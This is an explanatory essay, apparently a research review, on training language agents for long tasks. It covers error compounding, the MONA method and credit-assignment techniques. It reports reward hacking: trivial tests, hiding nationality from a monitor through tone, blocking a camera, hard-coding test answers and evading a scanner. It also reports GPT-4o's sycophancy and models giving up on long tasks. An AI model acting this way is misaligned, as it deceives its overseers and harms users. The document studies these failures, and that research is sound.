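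This result did not require rewarding the model for a million-step run. It is probably the clearest demonstration that reliability on short steps can be enough for a very long task. But every move had one right answer on which repeated attempts could agree, and the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out instructions from working out what to do.

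### When mistakes cluster or agents recover

The formula $p^n$ assumes that steps are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake, but neither assumption holds in real agent work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the computer use runs, which were mostly terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

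Agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs that contained a mistake, but in only 19% of such computer-use runs. If the chance of a first mistake is 3% at each step, a software run of 28 steps, the average in the study, has a 43% chance of containing no mistakes. If agents recover in 72% of the remaining runs, the overall success rate rises to 84%. By the same calculation, recovery raises the success rate of an average computer-use run of 33 steps from 17% to only 32%.

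Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. The software agents failed to notice the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to confirm a fix. Across the study, agents caught a mistake with nothing visibly broken in only about one run in seven. Recovery in these runs therefore depended heavily on quick feedback while the agent was working.

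More capable models do not necessarily correct themselves better. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison in which GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest of the three models fixed only 16.7%, possibly because its errors were harder. Developers can also directly train models to recover from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) describes a training method that compares how different branches of a run turn out and detects when an agent keeps returning to the same place.

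Recovery from mistakes also affects how to read METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. It suggested that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on, and falls more steeply for people than for models.

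*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot establish this, because the long and short tasks are different tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It will complete 63% of ten-minute tasks. Squaring that rate predicts 39% for twenty-minute tasks, but the agent will complete 47%. It appears to become more reliable as it works, although its failure rate is constant within each task.

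Zhao also compared how models did on the same steps in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of 24 and 48 small calculations, with the same first 24 in both. It got all of those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In the same comparison between chains of 48 and 96, gpt-oss-20b's success rate fell by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b.

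A model can therefore be less reliable at the same steps inside a long task than in a short one, and the table above is too optimistic for such models. Fixing this may not require slow rewards, since developers could put short problems inside long inputs and check the answers immediately.

### A learned sense of progress

Compounding explains how a model could carry out a plan, but not how it could tell halfway through whether the plan was working. Patel asked why progress hadn't slowed, and one answer is that training with checkable rewards also teaches models to make that judgment.

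A model solving a hard maths problem must repeatedly choose whether to continue with an approach or try another. Each choice involves an implicit estimate of how promising the unfinished work is. When a run succeeds, training strengthens the whole run, including the estimates that led the model to keep good ideas and drop bad ones. Over many problems, the model could acquire an internal evaluator that works before any reward arrives, and then apply it to partial work on longer tasks. The external reward would only have to keep the evaluator roughly accurate, much as people acquire scientific judgement from noisy, incomplete feedback.

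This argument replaces the idea of a single "horizon length" with three factors:

- **The evaluator** is the model's learned sense of whether partial work is promising.
- **Exploration** is how the model uses extra computing to try things out. It has to improve on the evaluator's first guesses faster than errors pile up. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and other board games, learned to evaluate positions but searched through moves with a fixed algorithm. A language model explores by writing out its reasoning, so training can improve how it searches, including how it frames a problem and which intermediate results it pursues.
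- **Plasticity** is how much later training can still change the network. Pretraining may commit most of it to predicting text, which would leave reinforcement learning to sharpen existing abilities more than create new ones.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason from a simple rule-based reward, fits this account. During training, its answers grew from a few hundred tokens to about ten thousand, while its accuracy on contest problems rose. A model that couldn't evaluate its progress would presumably gain little from writing so much more. But the longer answers don't show that this ability caused the improvement, or that it would work outside maths.

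Rahman and colleagues provide evidence on both sides. They asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and none succeeded in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs, so the models' evaluators seem weak there. The researchers then trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on human labels for individual steps. It located mistakes better than the large models did, and the skill carried over to scientific tasks it had not trained on. When it chose among several runs by other agents on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a terminal, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. A sense of progress can evidently be learned and reused, but this model learned it from detailed labels, while the argument depends on rewards for final results being enough.

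Proponents of the argument don't extend it to taste, by which they mean the ability to judge which long and uncertain projects are worth pursuing. They think training improves whatever the model itself is responsible for in a successful run. They compare this to an experiment in which Held and Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a chamber while the other rode in a small gondola and saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. Similarly, a child who carries out somebody else's science project learns to carry out projects, while a child who picks the question also learns something about which questions to pick.

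On this account, a model needs practice at choosing its own projects and seeing them through. Proponents admit this would be hard to arrange, because the value of a new idea or way of thinking often becomes clear only in hindsight. Some of the practice could still be fairly quick. A model could choose a small machine-learning experiment in the morning and have a result by evening, though it would learn less about choices whose results take years to appear.

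### Persistence, memory and better training

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, gives a less unified answer to Patel. Even if longer tasks need more computing per reward, developers may be using their computing far more efficiently. He thinks avoidable mistakes affect the efficiency of complex software more than brilliant ideas do. His example is a story that the original GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in too imprecise a format. Fixing a few such bugs could plausibly save more than the extra computing that long tasks need.

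Goedecke also points out that the ability to finish long tasks depends on more than intelligence. In late 2025, coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic suddenly became much better at finishing complex jobs. He suggests that they may have gained working memory, familiarity with their tools or a more suitable temperament. Developers, he suggests, could have produced such traits without vastly more computing power.

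Goedecke's main example is persistence. In an earlier study by Apple researchers, reasoning models failed at the Towers of Hanoi once it had enough disks. Goedecke says the models worked out that the solution would take hundreds of moves and refused to attempt it. Sinha and colleagues instead think the models had a plan but failed to execute it. Both problems could matter. At an error rate of one in 1,000, about what Meyerson and colleagues measured for short answers, a model that never gave up would still complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks only about 36% of the time.

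Goedecke's theory is that models now give up less often because developers trained them on longer and longer agent runs. If he is right, persistence is a poor example of a skill that short tasks alone can teach. His theory does suggest that long runs with little reward delay may be enough to teach it.

He does not measure how much each cause contributed. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* supports his general point, arguing that a steady trend in AI usually consists of many hard-won advances and that progress would have slowed without them. The lack of a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that long tasks were never a problem, since developers may have needed a series of improvements to overcome the difficulty.

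### Decisions that the steps do not contain

The running total and Towers of Hanoi tasks involve almost no decisions whose value becomes clear only later, because every step has a correct answer that a program can check immediately. METR's tasks leave more room for choice, but Ord notes that all the tasks he analysed could be scored automatically. Success on such tasks is therefore evidence of execution more than of judgement.

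The compounding formula also shows why the difference matters. Suppose a software project has 1,000 routine steps, each 99.99% reliable, and one early design choice that the model gets right 60% of the time. The project succeeds 54% of the time. Cutting the error rate of the routine steps tenfold raises that to 59%, and even perfect routine steps would raise it only to 60%. With three such design choices, the maximum is about 22%.

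The recovery that Rahman and colleagues saw in software might not help either, because a poor design can pass every test on the day the agent finishes, leaving the agent no error message to react to. A model might still choose well because of what it learned in pretraining, or because judgement from shorter projects carries over, but we can't tell whether it would from progress on checkable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress clearly accelerated around the release of reasoning models in 2024. Its evidence came mainly from programming and mathematics, and it cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

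## The view that short reward horizons are safer

Some safety researchers would rather not train models directly to earn distant rewards, even where such training works, whereas both views so far treat that skill as something developers want. A model rewarded for distant outcomes can learn any sequence of steps that leads to them, including ones its supervisors did not foresee and would not understand. These researchers would instead reward each step for how promising it looks to an overseer when the model takes it.

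### Cheating that takes several steps

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Some hacks take a single step, as when a chatbot tells a user what he wants to hear. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry more about hacks in which two or more steps together earn a reward that no single step would earn alone. A step here ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so one step can contain thousands of tokens.

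The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch because an early step can weaken the checks on later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations no human has seen before. Their example of a strategy people couldn't follow is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Because the rules of Go determine who has won, a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, people can't always tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

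Developers usually deal with reward hacking by penalising the bad behaviour they notice. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner for malicious code would catch the ransomware at first. But if the developer trains the agent against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

The proposed alternative is older than the paper. Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* for judging a system by how it works instead of by its results, and they credited the idea mostly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

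### How MONA trains a model

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the reward for the current step. The sum adds the rewards for all later steps up to the last one, $T$, with the usual discount. MONA drops the sum and maximises

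$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model that predicts people's ratings or a hand-written rule.

Dropping the sum of later rewards has the same effect as setting the discount factor to zero, but the model can still learn to plan ahead because the overseer approves steps that the overseer expects to help later. MONA therefore bases a step's future value on the overseer's expectations, whereas ordinary training bases it on what happened later in the run.

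The model first produces complete runs as usual. The training program then cuts each run into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the model as though every step were a separate run. No step gets credit for what came after it. Basic GRPO instead gives every token the advantage of the whole run.

A hypothetical programming task illustrates the effect. A model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns a reward of up to 0.1 for writing correct tests and up to 1 for passing them.

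| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Trivial but correct tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training compares total rewards, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal, so it doesn't push the model towards trivial ones.

MONA cuts the step delay to a single step, however long the task is. It also avoids the resolution delay, since an overseer can give an opinion on a research direction without waiting for its results. MONA could therefore train models to make decisions whose results take a long time to appear, but the training would only be as good as the overseer's forecasts of those results.

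### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where cheating increased the reward. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

The programming task used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, and 649 training problems. The model already coded well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, on an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA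 model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Its reward didn't favour writing thorough tests over trivial ones, so the better tests it wrote presumably came from habits it already had.

In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

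With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In its summary for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the model wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with the same figures, it wrote that the margin "needs careful consideration". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score dropped sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference.

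The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used tone. They suspect the model already avoided the subject before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, though the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's released data, not from an independent replication. Ordinary training produced an agent that cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

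Farquhar and colleagues also tested horizons between one step and the whole run. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but when the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. The horizon could safely be longer if the agent needed more boxes, and therefore more steps, to block the camera. A developer would want a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the cheat, but usually won't know how many steps the cheat takes.

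These experiments show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat when one exists, but they are weaker evidence about how often ordinary training would lead to such cheating elsewhere. The team also built an auction game in which two agents could have taken turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored ways to collude, such as using the size of their opening bids to signal how much they could pay. But they settled back into competitive bidding with both MONA and ordinary training.

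### What the method costs

MONA almost always earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximise the total. This did no harm in the programming task, where the measured reward was misleading. But where the reward is accurate, as in Go, a lower score means a worse player. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding Move 37.

They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when developers could mostly detect and correct cheating. Cheating has since become a more pressing problem. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. But hard-coding an answer can take only one step, and MONA does nothing to prevent single-step cheating. It may also miss steps that only look useful, because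 an overseer might well approve them. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that lists MONA among possible remedies, describes agents that call a search tool and then guess the answer anyway.

MONA's protection also depends on approval not being based on observed outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The cheating came back because the model being trained learned to sway the fixed model with the tone of its summaries. Approval is safest when the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task personally. Farquhar and colleagues expect a less restrictive kind to be the right choice in many cases, where the overseer judges whether the action would help the agent finish. If the overseer waits to see what happens and scores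 the action accordingly, MONA turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

Leaving the forecast to people who are better at it carries some of the same risk. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden clue to nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an agent that already did the task as intended, which real developers wouldn't have. As a more realistic source of approval, Heath tried simple classifiers trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. This result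 doesn't establish that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned to push boxes can't use them to cheat.

Even with good approval, MONA only removes an incentive for multi-step cheating. A model could still cheat this way because of goals or habits it picked up elsewhere in training.

### When immediate feedback causes the harm

There is also a safety argument against short reward horizons. A model rewarded for people's immediate reactions to its replies can learn to please them while causing problems they notice only later.

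In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it behaved this way. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

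The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

The checks before the release had much the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

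This is good evidence that quick approval can mislead both training and testing, but weaker evidence about how much harm the thumbs ratings did by themselves. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, makes the case more generally. Developers often ask raters to pick the better of two replies within a single session. Such labels are cheap, but they favour agreement and comfort even when disagreement would serve the user better. The paper cites a user whose speculative late-night chat became an all-consuming story. The assistant kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep, eating and grip on reality worsened over several days.

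### How the two arguments fit together

MONA guards against plans that nobody understands, but the GPT-4o update's sycophancy required no plan, since a single flattering reply could get a thumbs-up. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't solve sycophancy. The immediate rewards also differed, because a thumbs-up reflects how the reader feels about a reply, whereas approval in MONA is meant to forecast where an action will lead. An overseer who forecast carefully might have marked down replies that encouraged impulsive decisions.

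Delaying feedback could reduce sycophancy, because a user who follows bad advice may regret it within a month. But it could also bring back the danger that MONA is meant to avoid. A model trained on users' satisfaction after six months might learn to make them dependent on it, through many conversations that each look harmless. Heath describes a similar risk in recommendation systems, which can gradually shift people's tastes towards whatever keeps them engaged. Farquhar and colleagues have the same worry about training on simulated hindsight, in which raters see a simulation of what happened next. The researchers prefer to rely on foresight and treat sycophancy by other means.

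Neither argument therefore settles how long the reward horizon should be. Short horizons are safer when an overseer can tell early whether a step will do good in the long run, but dangerous when the reward reflects a pleasant first impression instead. OpenAI's expert testers apparently noticed something that the ratings didn't show, so early judgement can be better than quick metrics. But their unease was vague and didn't stop the release.

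### Plans that an overseer cannot appreciate

If overseers must approve every step in advance, a model may never learn good plans that the overseers can't recognise as good. This could seriously limit long-horizon judgement, where the best choice often looks doubtful at first.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than making one. An overseer who would never have thought of an experiment may still see that it's a good idea once a model proposes it. They also prove that MONA can do better than imitating an expert. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would collect if she took over after it. The model picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. The expert's own action is always one of the options, so the model's choice is at least as good as hers by this measure. If the model chooses this way at every step, it will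 earn at least as much in total as the expert would, and possibly more.

The proof assumes that the approval is accurate, which is hard to achieve when a decision's results take a long time to appear. People can often recognise a good bug fix because they have seen many fixes succeed or fail. They have seen far fewer research programmes through to the end, and if they underrate an unusual one, MONA will train the model to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the model explain its reasons before the overseer decides, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. A model might have won a panel of Go experts' approval for Move 37 by explaining it, but a persuasive argument might also have won their approval for a bad move.

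## Can credit be traced across a long delay?

MONA gives a step no credit for what happens after it. Developers who want late results to shape early decisions have to work out which decisions caused those results. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described this credit-assignment problem in 1961. He observed that a game of chess ends in a clear win or loss, but the result doesn't show which of the many decisions behind it were responsible for it. He gave writing a computer program as another example.

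### One wrong decision in fifty turns

Suppose an agent has 50 turns to add daily sales reports to an online shop. At turn 6 it decides to record order times without time zones. Its other 49 turns are sound. When the tests run after turn 50, some orders appear under the wrong day, and the run earns a reward of 0.

Suppose also that the model attempts this task 20 times. In 10 runs it makes the same mistake at turn 6, and only one of these runs succeeds, after the model notices the problem by chance and fixes it. In the other 10 it records the time zone, and 7 succeed. The model therefore has a 40% chance of success before turn 6. The mistake lowers the chance to 10%, and the right choice raises it to 70%. Ideally, training would discourage the mistake at turn 6 without changing what the model does in the other 49 turns.

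Across these 20 runs, GRPO gives every success an advantage of about +1.22 and every failure about −0.82, which applies to all 50 turns of the failed run. *ProbePO* (2026) points out that training penalises sound progress along with the mistake that ruined it. In a successful run, it reinforces a detour as strongly as the step that corrected it. *ProCredit* (2026) notes that RLOO and DAPO, two related methods, also give every turn of a run the same advantage.

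GRPO can still learn which choices affect the result if it has enough runs. The 10 runs with the mistake have an average advantage of −0.61, and the 10 without it average +0.61. A choice that has no effect on the result, such as the name of a variable, appears in both successful and failed runs, so its advantages average out to about zero. Any undeserved blame it receives in failed runs is noise, which shrinks as more runs are averaged.

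The number of runs needed depends on how much a decision matters. The choice at turn 6 changes the success rate by 60 points, and a difference that large reaches two standard errors after roughly 7 runs. A decision that changes the success rate by 5 points needs about 1,500. The number of turns between the decision and the test doesn't affect these figures. Long runs are harder to learn from mainly because more decisions share one result, so each decision usually accounts for less of it.

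### Discounting

Discounting assigns credit by distance from the reward, weighting a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. With the same discount factor, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004% of its weight.

Suppose that failure in the example counts as −1, each turn is one step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Turn 6, where the mistake occurs, gets $0.99^{44}$ of the blame, or 64%, while turn 49 gets 99%. Every turn after the mistake gets more blame than the mistake does. If each step is instead a token and each turn is 2,000 tokens long, the mistake is 88,000 steps before the reward and gets practically no blame. The discount factor would have to be about 0.999992 for the mistake to keep even half.

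Discounting makes more sense when rewards arrive throughout a task. It gives a decision little credit for distant rewards it probably didn't affect, which reduces noise but also hides real effects that appear late.

OpenAI had to make this trade-off in 2019 with OpenAI Five, its system for Dota 2. The system acted every 0.133 seconds, so a 40-minute game took about 18,000 steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.9993, for a horizon of 180 seconds, so at the start of the game, a reward at the end counts for less than 0.001% of its full value. OpenAI then continued training the agent with longer horizons. The agent won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains tapered off.

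A companion paper, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), gives a discount factor of $1 - 1/6300$, which puts the horizon at about 14 minutes. A reward 18,000 steps away keeps about 6% of its weight. This discount factor favoured destroying towers and winning over short-term gains such as kills. Training adjusted the network's memory across only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, at a time, so the ability to link actions to distant rewards presumably came from the discount factor and from the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

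These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can connect decisions to rewards thousands of steps later. But it helped that OpenAI Five earned rewards during the game as well as at the end, and that it could play as many games as OpenAI's computers could simulate.

### Learning from estimates or from results

Instead of dividing blame by distance, a training program can estimate how promising each situation is and look for the decision where the estimate changed. Richard Sutton, who wrote his 1984 doctoral thesis on credit assignment, developed a way to learn such estimates called *temporal-difference learning*. If $V(s_t)$ is the estimated future reward in situation $s_t$, then after each step the program makes the update

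$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the step and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Each estimate moves towards the one that follows it. In the example, the failed test first lowers the estimate for the situation just before turn 50. When another run passes through the same situations, the estimate before turn 49 falls too. In this simplest version, 44 runs must pass before the failure has any effect on the estimate just after turn 6.

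Until then, the early estimates are biased, meaning they are wrong in a consistent direction. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct this bias grows exponentially with the number of delay steps. Once the estimates are accurate, however, they are very useful, because the estimate drops from 40% to 10% as soon as the agent makes its mistake, 44 turns before the test.

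*Monte Carlo learning* uses only the results of complete runs. To estimate the chance of success after turn 6, it averages the final rewards of all runs that reached that point. This average is unbiased but noisy, because each run contributes a 0 or a 1 that also reflects everything else that happened in it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that delay also makes the noise worse, since the number of situations a late reward affects can grow exponentially with the delay.

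GRPO belongs to the Monte Carlo family, while PPO relies on estimates learned by a second network. Neither has shown a clear advantage in comparisons on language agents. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on simulated household tasks. The model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 54.4% of the time after training with PPO and 72.8% after GRPO. With 7 billion parameters, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% to 77.6%. PPO's second network is as large as the model itself, takes a lot of memory and can make training unstable, so many developers avoid it.

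### Return redistribution in RUDDER

RUDDER moves the reward itself. Its designers aimed for a task in which every step pays out at once whatever it contributes to the final result, so that no step has any expected reward left to wait for. They prove that this requires the reward for each step to equal the change in the expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}] = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

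where $q(s_t,a_t)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$.

To find these changes, the program trains a recurrent neural network on completed runs to predict the final return at every step. Each step then receives the difference between successive predictions as its reward. In the example, an accurate network would predict 0.4 until turn 6 and 0.1 just after it, so turn 6 would receive −0.3. The remaining −0.1 would fall on later turns, as the chances of noticing the mistake ran out. The total reward over the run doesn't change, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy doesn't either. Poor predictions therefore slow learning but don't change which policy is best.

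They explain the benefit with a watch repairer deciding whether a brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known, but the delivery costs come later and vary with things like the weather. If she has learned from past deliveries what usually causes extra costs, she can set those costs aside and needs far fewer repairs to find out whether the brand is profitable.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning. Adding it to PPO also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in games with delayed rewards. In both settings, the program can observe a great many completed runs, which the prediction network needs.

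Later researchers tried simpler ways to divide the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that spreads the return evenly over all steps, much as GRPO does, and another that fits rewards for random subsets of steps to the total return.

### How the need for samples grows

The exponential results are worst cases for simple methods. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) measured the effect of a longer horizon in a toy task where a network labelled handwritten digits and earned a reward of 1 for each correct label. No label affects the next digit, so the task has no real delay. The researchers created an artificial one by also giving each label credit for later rewards, with horizons $h$ from 1 to 256 steps.

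The additional rewards are pure noise. The researchers set $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$, which makes the variance of the discounted sum

$$\frac{(h+1)^2}{4h}$$

times the variance of a single reward. The factor is 1 when $h$ is 1 and about 64 when $h$ is 256. Since the number of samples needed to average out noise is proportional to its variance, the need for samples should grow roughly in proportion to the horizon.

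Hilton and colleagues found that the horizon mostly changed the coefficient, not the exponent, of the relationship between compute and the best network size. A longer horizon therefore multiplied the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale. Longer horizons seemed to worsen one of the exponents, but the researchers attribute this to networks that hadn't trained for long enough. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites their finding to support adjusting how long language agents may interact based on how capable they are.

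This is encouraging for long tasks, since proportional growth is much more manageable than exponential growth. But the experiment captures only part of the difficulty, because a wrong label doesn't change the next digit. When an agent makes a wrong decision at turn 6, it has to work with the changed code for the rest of the run.

### Hindsight credit

By 2026 many researchers were trying to replace GRPO's uniform advantage. Throughout their survey, Chen and colleagues found that a single reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. Some train process reward models to grade each step, but the methods below try to get more information from the final result. Most tests of these methods use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product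 that fits a description.

Hindsight methods look at how common an action is among successful runs. In the example, 7 of the 8 successes recorded the time zone, or 87.5%, while only 50% of all runs did. The ratio of the two is 1.75. For the mistake it is 12.5% over 50%, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, this ratio also shows how much the action changed the chance of success:

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{P(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

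Counting actions like this rarely works for language models, which can word the same action in many ways. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the model itself to estimate the left-hand side. After a successful run, the program shows the model how the run ended and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. Actions that score above the run's average get more credit. The model doesn't have to generate new text, so this step takes only 8.3% of the training time. On WebShop, HCAPO also shortened the agent's runs to an average of about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO.

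HCAPO helps less with the failed run. It multiplies each hindsight score by the reward, which is 0, so every turn scores 0 and turn 6 looks no different from the rest. The model has to learn about the mistake indirectly, from the extra credit that the right choice gets in successful runs. The method also depends on the model's ability to recognise in hindsight what mattered, and Tan and colleagues warn that small models may do this less precisely.

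*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the right-hand side of the equation instead. The program merges identical situations from all the runs in a group into one graph, then works backwards from the successes and failures to estimate the chance of success in each situation. An action's credit is the change in the logarithm of that chance, which is ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 for the mistake and ln(0.7/0.4) = +0.56 for the right choice. The program rescales the credits among actions taken in the same situation, which gives −1 and +1 here, and adds them to the GRPO advantage. Turn 6 of the failed run gets a total of −1.82.

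This does what the example calls for, and the extra calculations take just 0.062% of the training time. But it works only if different runs reach identical situations. They often do in a simulated kitchen, but in a software project, two runs will seldom have exactly the same files after the first few turns. When only one run reaches a situation, the step credit is zero, which leaves only the GRPO advantage. The derivation also assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same situation.

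GraphHCA also can't distinguish between situations that are far from success. It multiplies the chance of success by 0.95 for each step and treats anything below 0.01 as 0.01, so every situation more than about 90 steps from success gets the same value. The household tests stopped after 50 steps and didn't reach this limit, but developers would have to change the settings for longer tasks.

### Re-running from intermediate points

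A more direct way to test whether a decision mattered is to rerun the task from around that point. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called ProVer that does this. A separate language model compares a successful run with failed ones and proposes a stretch of up to four turns that may have determined the outcome. ProVer then restores the environment to just before and just after that stretch, lets the agent continue 8 times from each point, and compares the success rates.

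In the example, ProVer might pick turn 6 of a run that recorded the time zone. About 40% of the continuations from before the choice would succeed, and about 70% of those from after it. ProVer would add the difference of 0.3 to the advantage of turn 6. It uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so turn 6 would have an advantage of 0.9 and the other turns 0.6. ProVer adds credit only in successful runs, so all 50 turns of the failed run would still get −0.4.

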